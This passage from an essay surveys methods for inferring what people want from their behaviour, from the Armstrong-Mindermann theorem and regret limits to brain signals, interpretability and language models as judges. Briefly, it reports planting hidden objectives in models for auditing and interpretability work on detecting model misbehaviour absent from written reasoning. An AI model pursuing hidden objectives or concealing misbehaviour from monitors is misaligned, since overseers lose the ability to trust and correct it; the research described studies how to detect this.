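Their second model assumes that the user is noisily rational about their current estimate of each film's value and that this estimate approaches the truth. Under this model, the less popular choices are informative too. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies, so that an experienced user picks thrillers on 73% of evenings. The user chooses at random for the first 20 evenings and behaves like an experienced user from then on. The recommender infers the difference in value from how often the user has picked each genre overall. After 100 evenings, the expected share of thrillers is about 68%, which implies a difference of 0.77. After 1,000 evenings, it is about 72.5%,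 which implies 0.97, because the early random choices make up a smaller share of the total.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices if the user learns at a similar rate. The guarantee is weak when the user rarely picks some options, and it requires the observer to know $\beta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that noisy rationality is a poor model of limited human reasoning, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option and still choose at random.

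Both models assume that experience eventually corrects people's mistakes. But someone who hated their only visit to the opera at nine may never go again, even if they would love it now. An observer using either model would conclude that this person doesn't like opera. Some errors persist despite plenty of experience. The students who misjudged how long their theses would take had presumably handed in many assignments before.

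### A limit on how badly people do

Instead of assuming that anyone becomes optimal, an observer can set a limit on how far from optimal they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that several people share a reward function and that each person $k$ comes with a declared upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on their regret. A reward function $R$ remains possible only if

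$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_k, R) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every person } k.$$

The method doesn't require knowing why anyone falls short. Adding a person never enlarges the set of candidate reward functions, and Kim and colleagues give exact conditions for when it shrinks the set.

In the salad and cake example, who is excluded depends mostly on the limit. A limit of 1 per day excludes only the person who tries to fail, whose regret is 2. A limit of 0.5 also excludes the person who wants to eat healthily but is tempted, whose regret is 0.8. A limit of 0.1 excludes the guilty person as well. None of these limits excludes the indifferent person, whose regret is zero.

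Kim and colleagues deal with indifference by comparing the demonstrators with a baseline known to be worse, such as acting at random. They select the reward function that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over that baseline. With only one demonstrator, this can amount to assuming that people want what they do. In the cake example, if the rewards for the four actions must add up to a fixed total, the advantage over random choice is largest when all the reward goes to planning salad and eating cake.

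The method becomes more useful with several people who make different mistakes. Suppose Anna and Ben both want to get to work quickly. Anna knows a shortcut in the north of the city and Ben knows one in the south, and each loses 0.1 by missing the other's. Anna's longer route in the south might suggest that she enjoys the scenery there. But if they share the same reward function, Ben would then lose something by taking the southern shortcut, on top of the 0.1 he loses in the north. If the limit on Ben's regret is 0.1, this explanation is impossible. If it is 0.3, the southern scenery could still be worth up to 0.2 more than the shortcut.

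Kim and colleagues prove that enough demonstrators of this kind can reveal which behaviour is optimal even if none of them comes close to it. They tested this on a grid with 20 hidden portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew about only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred rewards. This shortfall should be zero, and it fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a method based on noisy rationality, it only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. That method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, so it treats their shared ignorance of most portals as a preference.

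They found a similar pattern with a small language model that learned to judge answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one of five tools correctly. With all five, the model preferred a perfect answer to one with a mistake about 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. The method based on noisy rationality averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

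In both tests, all the demonstrators had the same goal. Real commuters may have different goals. Anna may take the long way because she likes the river, and Ben's hurry is not evidence that she doesn't. The method can also fail for a single person if the limit on regret is too strict. In the two-option version of the student's case, the student who cares about the deadline but misjudges the work has a regret of 0.4. A declared limit of 0.3 would exclude this correct explanation and leave the wrong one, that the student hardly cares about the deadline.

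Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the right limits may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with generous limits and gradually tightening them while checking how well the inferred rewards perform on other data. When the aim is to help someone do better than they do now, judging that performance requires already knowing what the person wants in at least some tasks.

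## Looking inside the person instead of at behaviour

All these methods infer what people want from what they do. Theorem 1 is also about policies, and two systems with the same policy can work differently inside. One calculator might multiply while another looks up each answer in a stored table, but both would show the same answers. Someone's behaviour may not show whether they gave in to temptation at the fridge or felt guilty while planning their meals, but examining their brain might.

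### Alice's call

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this in an appendix with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards include a third king and two tens, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have. But he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the hand, but she calls, which means she matches Bob's bet and they compare cards to see who wins.

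Perhaps Alice wants money and judges her chances by the cards, so she expects to win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win big, and judges her chances by his confidence, so she expects to lose. Suppose calling leaves her $100 better off than folding if she wins and $100 worse off if she loses. Judging by the cards, she expects to gain about $99.80 on average by calling. If Bob's confidence convinces her that she has only a 10% chance of winning, she expects to lose $80 on average, as she hopes. Within this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice chooses sensibly under both explanations, given what she believes, so neither describes someone who aims for what they least want.

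Armstrong and Mindermann then imagine reading the program that Alice follows. They write two short versions.

| | Program for money | Program for love |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the chance of winning from | Alice's cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Calls if that chance is | above 50% | below 50% |

Anyone who could read the program would know which Alice was playing. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the program works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose someone changes the name of the second program's variable to "chance of losing". The program now describes a woman who wants money and thinks confident players are bluffing. The calculation and her play in every hand stay the same.

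The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a symbol inside a system comes to stand for something in the world. Whatever symbols a person's brain uses, they aren't labelled with what they stand for.

An observer could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob is holding. If she calls on a hand she knows she will lose, most people would conclude that she wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this kind of test in a footnote, but add that people make a huge number of normative assumptions when they interpret each other's behaviour. People who conclude that Alice wants to lose are assuming that she isn't deliberately acting against her own wishes.

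### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of its policy. *White-box* knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the policy, including its parts and how they connect. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds what each part does or means, with labels such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". For Alice, black-box knowledge covers when she calls and folds. White-box knowledge is her program with random strings in place of the names, and structured white-box knowledge is the program with the right names.

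A machine's inputs and outputs don't determine its algorithm, as the two calculators show. Unless engineers can open a machine, they have to infer how it works from its inputs and outputs, and they choose whichever model suits their purpose, such as controlling the machine. Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity is very effective for this kind of inference.

Labels are harder to justify. In Armstrong's diagram of an agent, observations feed into beliefs and preferences, which both feed into the action selector. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves the shape of the diagram unchanged. Shrinking both parts to wires that only pass information along, and labelling everything else "action selector", gives almost exactly the indifferent pair. Labelling nearly everything "preferences", with only a small action selector left over, gives the greedy pair. Armstrong expects simplicity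 to favour such divisions, because they don't require anyone to specify where one part ends and the next begins.

One reader objected that dividing a program into parts often makes it shorter. For example, hockey teams switch ends for the second period, so a game is much easier to describe if the description separates the goal a team is attacking from how the team plays. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a program most is unlikely to be the one that best separates preferences from everything else.

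The hockey example still suggests a useful test, because the same skills can serve different goals. Someone uses much the same skills to drive to work, to the dentist and to the beach. If researchers found a pattern of brain activity for the destination, and changing it sent the driver somewhere else by a sensible route, they would have good grounds for calling that pattern a goal. But people go to the dentist for the sake of something else, and there may be no similar pattern for that further purpose.

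Armstrong proposes adding assumptions about what the labels mean. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, so a new observation should usually affect the "beliefs" part more, which rules out swapping the two labels. In his optimistic scenario, a few such assumptions would let an algorithm sort a brain into plausible parts. He also describes a pessimistic scenario, where preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that the algorithm can't separate them even with extensive examples. Either way, people would have to supply some of the assumptions, because he thinks observation alone can provide at most white-box knowledge of how the brain works.

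### Preferences that no part contains

Another reader questioned whether preferences are part of the mechanism at all. The brain might contain quantities $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and so on, with

$$\text{preferences} = f(a, b, c, d, \dots),$$

where only an onlooker ever calculates $f$. A household's monthly spending on food can be like this. Nobody in the house may have written the figure down or even thought about it, but anyone with the receipts can add it up. Searching the house for a piece of paper with the total on it would fail.

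Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting robots and people, but thought they might be a natural one after some work on defining them. The reader also raised the reverse problem, that a program could calculate something called "preferences" and immediately delete it without affecting what the program does. Finding a part that fits the label would therefore not be enough.

If this reader is right, studying the brain would still help, because it would reveal the inputs to $f$. But it wouldn't reveal $f$ itself, and different choices of $f$ would assign different preferences to the same brain. Whether one of those choices is correct depends on what preferences are.

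### Desires that never reach behaviour

A comment under Christiano's essay makes nearly the opposite claim, that some desires exist in the brain without affecting behaviour. It describes an agent with two desires, X and Y, and a simple mechanism that blocks any action that doesn't serve X. Even the agent's complete policy would not reveal Y. The commenter thinks people could be like this, because they have filters that stop them from acting on certain desires or even talking about them.

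An extreme case is someone who is conscious but completely paralysed. This person does nothing in any situation, so their policy is consistent with wanting nothing. But they may be in pain and want it to stop, and an observer who knew their policy perfectly could not tell this from the policy alone.

Another reader suspected that a desire people profess but never act on is usually a pretence, and asked how anyone could tell whether it was real by inspecting a brain without changing it. One answer is that a real but blocked desire would affect behaviour if something removed the block. Christiano's table lists what a person would do after every sequence of observations, but not after every change to the brain, so knowing the mechanism would add information that the table lacks.

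For the paralysed person, the relevant change is obvious, since doctors can ask what the person would do if their nerves worked. For ordinary inhibitions, somebody has to decide which changes remove an obstacle and which alter the person. A shy man might sing in public after a few drinks. The alcohol may have released a desire he always had, or created one he doesn't have when sober. Armstrong's agent with two buttons raised the same question, because pressing X could count as either removing an obstacle or altering the agent.

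### Value signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have found brain cells that seem to calculate value. As Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) explain in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, some neurons represent how valuable something is to the individual during a decision, while dopamine neurons encode *reward prediction errors*, which measure how much better or worse things are going than expected. If someone expects a dinner worth 0.5 and the smell from the kitchen raises their estimate to 0.8, the error is +0.3. If the kitchen then turns out to be closed, the estimate drops to zero and the error is −0.8. In reinforcement learning, a positive error makes the behaviour that led to it more likely.

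These signals are probably the best evidence that the brain contains something like a reward function. They count against the explanation that a person wants nothing, because someone indifferent to everything would have no differences in value to represent. They also help distinguish a reward function from its negative. If an experience makes people more likely to repeat whatever led to it, the natural interpretation is that the experience was rewarding. That interpretation rests on the fairly modest assumption that learning generally serves what people want.

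Using the signals to separate the reward function from the planner is harder. In the salad and cake example, neurons that track the option a person is about to choose would indicate cake both in the person who likes it and in the one who wants to be healthy but is tempted. In the tempted person, their activity would combine the value of the food with the extra weight the planner gives to cake within reach.

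Researchers might be able to find the two contributions separately, with one process favouring salad and another temporarily making cake more appealing. Finding both would rule out the explanation that the person simply likes cake, which behaviour alone can't do. But that added appeal could still be either a temptation or a sudden, genuine appetite, and its location in the brain wouldn't show which.

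Learning signals have a similar problem. Nicotine increases dopamine, which is one reason people find it hard to stop smoking. A cigarette may produce one of the strongest reward signals of the day, even for a smoker who wants to quit. A machine that treated this signal as the smoker's reward function would buy them more cigarettes. Christiano's point about reproductive success applies here, because a process can explain why someone behaves as they do without describing what they want.

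Brain scans are also easy to misinterpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. If software tests 50,000 spots and chance alone produces a positive result once in a thousand tests, about 50 spots will appear to respond.

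Better statistics can fix that mistake, but not the problem with *reverse inference*, which means inferring a mental state from activity in a brain area. The same area usually contributes to several functions. Suppose an area is active 90% of the time when people want something and 60% of the time when they don't. Seeing it active multiplies the odds that someone wants something by only 1.5.

### Reading goals out of artificial networks

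Studying artificial neural networks avoids many of the practical difficulties of studying brains, because researchers can record every number inside a network, change any of them, and run the network again.

Xu and colleagues looked for similar value signals in language models. They trained a *probe*, a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would answer a problem correctly. The probe needed less than 1% of the neurons in a layer. In one model, they then switched off the most important 1% of neurons in each of four layers, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they switched off the same number of random neurons. Factual recall hardly changed in the layer where they also tested it. They call this causal evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen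 neurons may matter only because their activity is unusually large.

But Xu and colleagues chose the reward themselves, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. The neurons they found contain information about whether the model will succeed by that standard, which doesn't show that the model wants to succeed. A student who hardly cares about a deadline may still accurately predict whether they will meet it, and losing that ability could ruin their planning.

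In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted objectives in two models so that they would know what there was to find. Using small add-on modules, they trained each model to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend Ptolemy's ancient theory of planetary motion, or insert advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then subtracted the internal activity explained by features from a panel of reference models and searched what remained. On average, the features they found were 5 to 22 times as active when a model expressed its planted objective as in comparison answers. Suppressing these features strongly enough reduced expression of the objectives from 1.000 to 0.000 on the researchers' scale.

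This result is impressive, but the researchers could check it only because they already knew the objectives, which were also visible in the models' answers. Suppressing the features shows that they cause the behaviour, but they would cause it whether a model was pursuing dessert sales as a goal or had just acquired a habit of mentioning the dessert. Similarly, a surgeon who could switch off someone's urge to eat cake would learn where the urge came from, but not whether the person was better off without it.

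Other tools produce labels directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a way to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, because the output of earlier tools was hard to interpret. This comes closer to structured white-box knowledge, as long as the text is accurate.

### Several explanations for one network

Complete access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee a unique explanation of how it works, even when the network is tiny. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A staircase light with a switch at each end often works like this. One way to compute "exclusive or" is to check that at least one switch is up, but not both. Another is to check whether only the first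 is up, then whether only the second is, and accept either.

Méloux and colleagues searched for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical steps, or more than 45,000 in total. In a separate search, they started with two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. These fits passed a demanding test, in which changing a step of the algorithm had to produce the same effect as changing the matching activity in the network. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one either.

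Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result that closely resembles Theorem 1. To claim that a network runs an algorithm, researchers need a mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's steps. If the mapping can be as complicated as they like, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched untrained language models, whose internal settings were random, to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The unrestricted mapping plays the same role as the unrestricted planner in Theorem 1, which allows any reward function to fit.

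Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which are simple enough to avoid the problem. This assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Still, Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler mappings became enough for a perfect match. A perfect match with a simple mapping is therefore some evidence that the network has learned the algorithm.

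Larger systems may also be less ambiguous than these results suggest. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on up to four tasks at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. A brain performs far more tasks. But with only one task, the number of explanations rose steeply as the network grew.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more optimistic, and thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In the last layer of an early image model, hardly any neurons were easy to interpret, but improvements to the network's design raised the share to at least 99%. If Cammarata is right, labelling the parts of a network may be easier than many researchers feared. But we can know that a neuron responds to pictures of cake without knowing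 whether anything in the network favours cake.

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully. Lindsey attributes the change to pressing safety needs, such as investigating misbehaviour and monitoring models that do more of their reasoning unwritten. The team now concentrates more on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning.

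This more practical work can succeed without a complete explanation because engineers can specify in advance much of the behaviour they don't want, such as breaking into someone else's computer. A machine that examined a person's brain to find out what they wanted would need similar guidance about which processes serve the person's aims and which interfere with them.

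## Using human judgements about what counts as a mistake

People routinely distinguish each other's aims from their errors, and they often agree on which is which. Most people who heard about the student's late paper would say that the student misjudged the work. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Nobody could reach such judgements from behaviour and simplicity alone, so people must share further assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. A machine given those assumptions could use them to choose among compatible pairs.

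### Why asking is not enough

Asking people which of their actions were mistakes doesn't by itself determine their values, because their answers are also behaviour and so are already in Christiano's table. The person who plans to eat salad but eats cake might say, "I wish I hadn't eaten that." A compatible pair has to reproduce this sentence but doesn't have to imply that it is true. Perhaps the person wants to be healthy and is reporting a failure. Or perhaps they want cake and also want their friends to think them disciplined, in which case eating the cake and regretting it aloud both serve their goals perfectly. The indifferent planner also produces the sentence, as it produces everything else the person does.

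In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong extends this point to everything people have written. One of the simplest explanations of someone's behaviour is that they are always rational, and that psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias are mere "speech acts", like a dishonest politician's promises. Knowing every other human's complete policy doesn't change this.

Believing what people say about themselves is therefore a normative assumption. It is reasonable, but needs exceptions for lies, jokes, exaggeration and self-deception. Armstrong gives the example of a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before using it as evidence of what people value, a sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how warfare has changed since. Answering these questions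 requires the understanding of human preferences and biases that the machine was supposed to get from the text.

### A few labelled examples

Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which programmers break this circle with a few labels. They might tell an algorithm that anchoring is a bias in one particular experiment, that people are at least weakly rational, and that people often overlook options they have never seen. The algorithm uses these labels to form rough categories of preferences, beliefs and biases. The labels contain little information, but they let the algorithm use other information. Once it has a rough category for biases, for example, it can treat a paper on overconfidence as evidence about overconfidence, rather than as a string of words that a psychologist was likely to type.

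In the pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise. Armstrong has argued that anchoring is formally very close to a taste and has little in common with racial bias or hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew it would happen. Some biases may therefore resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases. The brain also reuses its parts, so that moral concern about purity, for example, draws on disgust. An algorithm that sorted cases by similarity would make large errors wherever it had no labels, and each correction would help only with similar cases. A cleverer algorithm wouldn't solve the problem. Armstrong notes that even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would fail to classify images if its labels were wrong or didn't cover enough ambiguous cases.

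Since people interpret each other easily, a machine might find the part of the brain that does this and copy it. Armstrong calls this part the "Human Agency Interpreter" and thinks it works largely by empathy, with people projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto others. But the interpreter could be as entangled with the rest of the brain as preferences are, in which case a machine would already need a human theory of mind to find it.

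Armstrong later studied how concepts carry over to new cases. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. The concept of a mistake is harder to extend. For example, someone who spends their savings on costumes for an online game character resembles both a compulsive gambler and a person with an expensive hobby.

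### Comparing what people do with what they approve of

Economists distinguish *revealed* preferences, which they infer from choices, from *stated* preferences, which people report. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Sammy Martin suggests learning from the differences between them. A machine would observe what someone does and ask which actions they approve of. If the same preferences and beliefs produce both the actions and the approvals, but different biases affect each, any difference between them must come from bias. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their choices than in their stated preferences. Racial bias can also affect what people do without affecting what they approve of.

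Let $p_{\text{act}}$ be the planner behind the person's actions and $p_{\text{app}}$ the one behind their approvals. Martin's proposal is to find a single reward function $R$ for which

$$p_{\text{act}}(R) = \pi_{\text{act}} \quad \text{and} \quad p_{\text{app}}(R) = \pi_{\text{app}}.$$

Without further assumptions, Theorem 1 applies to these equations too. Two planners that ignore rewards can fit any actions and approvals, and reversing the signs of both planners and the reward function leaves everything the person does and says unchanged. Martin accepts that a machine would still need labels and explicit information about what counts as a bias, but hopes it would need much less.

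In the salad and cake example, someone who eats cake and approves of salad probably isn't simply a cake lover with no conflict about it. But they could be a tempted person whose approval is right, or a guilty person whose approval is the mistake. The difference between action and approval reveals a bias, but not which of the two is biased. Martin thinks that approval is typically less biased than action, "or at least differently" biased, and only the stronger claim, that it is less biased, would settle this case. Comparing the two also can't reveal a bias that affects both equally. For example, a student with the planning fallacy takes the easy pace and, when asked in advance, approves of it.

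What people approve of also depends on how someone asks them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied the comparisons used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of examples. Their examples were short clips from a driving game in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. In one hypothetical three-move clip, the car collects a coin while driving away from the goal. In another, it drives straight towards the goal without yet reaching it. The first clip has the higher score so far (−2 against −3), but the second shows better decisions.

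A person who wants the highest final score could prefer either clip, depending on whether they compare points or decisions. Training people to use one of these comparisons, or showing them the relevant totals, brought their answers close to what that comparison would produce. In some cases, changing only the wording of the question also affected their answers. The scoring rules never changed, so a program built on the wrong assumption about how people compared the clips could infer the wrong goal from sincere answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research that treats such answers as survey measurements instead of observations of stable preferences.

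### Armstrong's research agenda

Armstrong's research agenda combines many small judgements into an overall account of what someone wants. Its basic unit is the *partial preference*, a comparison in someone's mental model between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. These models are part of how the brain works, so the impossibility result about behaviour doesn't cover them. Armstrong acknowledges that treating them as preferences is a normative assumption that no fact about the world requires.

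The machine would learn partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions. Long conversations are riskier because they can create new preferences. The machine would then generalise the answers, weight them by how strongly the person feels, and add them up. *Meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer, would adjust the weights.

Suppose someone's preference for cake for its taste has a weight of 5, and their preference for salad for their health has a weight of 4, so the sum favours cake. If they also wish they cared more about their health, that wish might raise the second weight to 6, and the sum would favour salad. But the wish might come from guilt that they would like to be rid of. The result depends on which wishes count and how much, so the agenda requires the same kind of decision about wishes that other methods require about actions. Armstrong aims for an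 adequate result rather than an elegant one, and hopes that many different ways of combining preferences would all avoid disaster. He gave the approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI.

One reader objected that they value positive conscious experiences but have no way of telling which physical systems have them, so they couldn't see how standard machine learning would extend this preference to unfamiliar cases. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this. Another reader was wary of the meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them.

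### How much people's judgements vary

Using human judgements about mistakes is easiest when people agree about what is rational. The best-known disagreement is over the *Allais paradox*, named after the economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, a person makes two choices between lotteries, each decided by drawing one of 100 tickets.

| | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
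| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky option | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This violates the *sure-thing principle*, under which people should ignore tickets that pay the same whichever option they take. Without tickets 12 to 100, the two choices are identical. Allais thought the pattern was reasonable because a guaranteed million has a special appeal. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had made the principle part of his theory of rational choice, violated it himself when Allais questioned him, then concluded that he had made an error. A machine designed on Savage's view would correct such choices, while one designed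 on Allais's view would leave them alone.

Slovic and Tversky put the dispute to 29 people in 1974, giving each an argument against their own choices. Some changed their minds, but violating the principle remained the most common response. When 147 people later made similar choices for real money, 60 violated the principle at first, and 32 of them switched to following it after reading an argument for it. But of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to the pattern Allais defended after reading an argument for that pattern. The share violating the principle was about 41% both before and after the arguments. Nielsen and Rehbeck found more support for Savage in 2022, when 83% of people in their experiment wanted their choices to obey the principle. Three-quarters of those then broke it, and when they saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle.

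These results make it hard to define a mistake as something a person would take back on reflection. If the person's judgement depends on which argument they have just read, a machine that selects the arguments can determine what counts as a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann collect further evidence of variation. In 1984, Miller found that Americans tended to explain the same behaviour more by character and Indians more by circumstances, which she attributed to different cultural ideas of what a person is. If someone breaks a promise, an explanation based on character might be that they didn't care about keeping it, while one based on circumstances might be that they cared but something got in the way. Schuman and Ludwig found in 1983 that people's reports of their own values can also change with the order of the questions. For instance, people become more willing to let another country restrict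 imports after saying that their own country may do so. People are also partly blind to their own biases.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any account of a person's goals and errors also contains information about whoever produced it, including their culture, their personality and how they were asked. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on people's assessments of themselves. But the resulting disagreements are not about whether people want nothing at all or always aim for what they like least. Human judgements are therefore consistent enough to exclude the degenerate pairs, though they help less in choosing between the tempted person and the guilty one.

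### What language models change

Language models learn from the material in Armstrong's optimistic scenario, including psychology papers, fiction and encyclopaedias. A model asked about the student's late paper can readily suggest the planning fallacy as an explanation.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes should make people more optimistic about one part of AI alignment. He was addressing researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long argued that alignment is very difficult. In an essay by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a wish-granting machine throws her out of it. Barnett argued that GPT-4 can recognise that such an outcome is bad, and say so when asked, about as reliably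 as an average person. He concluded that researchers were close to having a usable function for telling good outcomes from bad ones, which MIRI had expected to be hard to specify. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was making it *prefer* those things. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise. He accepted another reader's summary of his point, which was that a very short program can now query GPT about what is good. A critic responded that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and doesn't solve alignment. Defenders of Barnett objected to the analogy because a stranger on the phone would be slow and lack context, while a language model could be part of the machine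 and follow its reasoning. Others doubted that a model's predictions could be clearly distinguished from its preferences. Vojta Kovarik thought current models do care about people's preferences, but that the problem had always been to make powerful systems care *robustly*, including under much more pressure to optimise.

Barnett's point is important for choosing between planner-reward pairs. Armstrong had argued that nobody knew a simple way to get from a policy to a list of the person's biases. Asking a language model is now a simple way to get a rough list, if we don't count the complexity of the model itself. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the model learned from what people wrote about each other and the programmer has chosen to trust its answers. The comparison with a stranger on the phone also has some force. An average person can usually tell whether someone wants to be thrown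 out of a building, but is a poor judge of whether a city council that builds on a flood plain is accepting a risk or misunderstanding it. Christiano wanted machines to improve on human decisions in cases like the second.

Researchers already use language models in this way. *Masked IRL* (2025) presents a method for learning rewards from demonstrations and spoken or written instructions. A language model judges which features of the situation are relevant, and training discourages the reward function from depending on the others. The language model also uses the demonstration to clarify ambiguous instructions. If a robot sees someone carry coffee the long way round a laptop and hears "be careful", the demonstration alone doesn't show whether the laptop or the colour of the desk matters, but common sense suggests that it's the laptop.

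### How closely models share these judgements

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, compared how models and people interpret choices. They used an earlier experiment in which people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Picking one sweet over a bag of two others is strong evidence of liking it, whereas picking one electric shock over two is weak evidence. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. For shocks, its rankings correlated at only 0.74 with the best-fitting rational theory, so where people departed from the theory, the model's rankings were closer to people's.

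But GPT-4o was much worse at predicting what people would choose. On thousands of choices between gambles, its step-by-step predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the option that pays more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Liu and colleagues point out that people also interpret others as more rational than they are. A machine that interpreted people the same way would tend to mistake their errors for preferences.

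Models can also infer preferences from choices that reveal none. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who wanted more money would make the same choice. Yet GPT-4o inferred in all of its written answers that people preferred Tenits, and both models then tended to favour Tenits themselves.

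In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models research on *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. GPT-4o normally gave losses about 9% more weight. After reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion and described it as a bias, it gave them 79% more. The effect on Qwen was much smaller. This looks like Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, in which a machine learns from a psychology paper how people behave but not that the behaviour is a mistake. However, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the models may have been following it. The experiment also measured the models' own choices, and a model could copy a bias and still be able to identify it as one.

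The same limitation applies to *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which gave models classic tests of human bias. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more like humans, but often gave the rational answer to questions about beliefs. This fits the common view that false beliefs are mistakes and unusual preferences are not, but it doesn't show that the models draw that distinction when they judge people.

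Models may also lack some of the biases that affect human judgements of others. People who know where someone's belongings have been moved tend to overestimate the chance that the owner will look there, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) found no such effect in GPT-5, which predicted with near certainty in every condition that people would act on their own beliefs. Lacking this bias should help a model work out what someone believed, and so whether they made a mistake, but it could also mislead the model about how people will judge each other.

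GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 are now old models, and newer ones may do better. But even a model that agreed closely with people on familiar cases might not agree with them on unfamiliar ones, because models and people can make the same choices through different mechanisms, as *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) points out.

### Predicting a judgement and relying on it

In 1851, the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a mental illness. In planner-reward terms, he attributed their escape to a faulty planner, when they were competently pursuing the freedom they wanted. A language model trained only on the writings of Cartwright and his supporters could have predicted their judgements perfectly, but a machine that relied on those predictions would have tried to cure people of wanting to be free.

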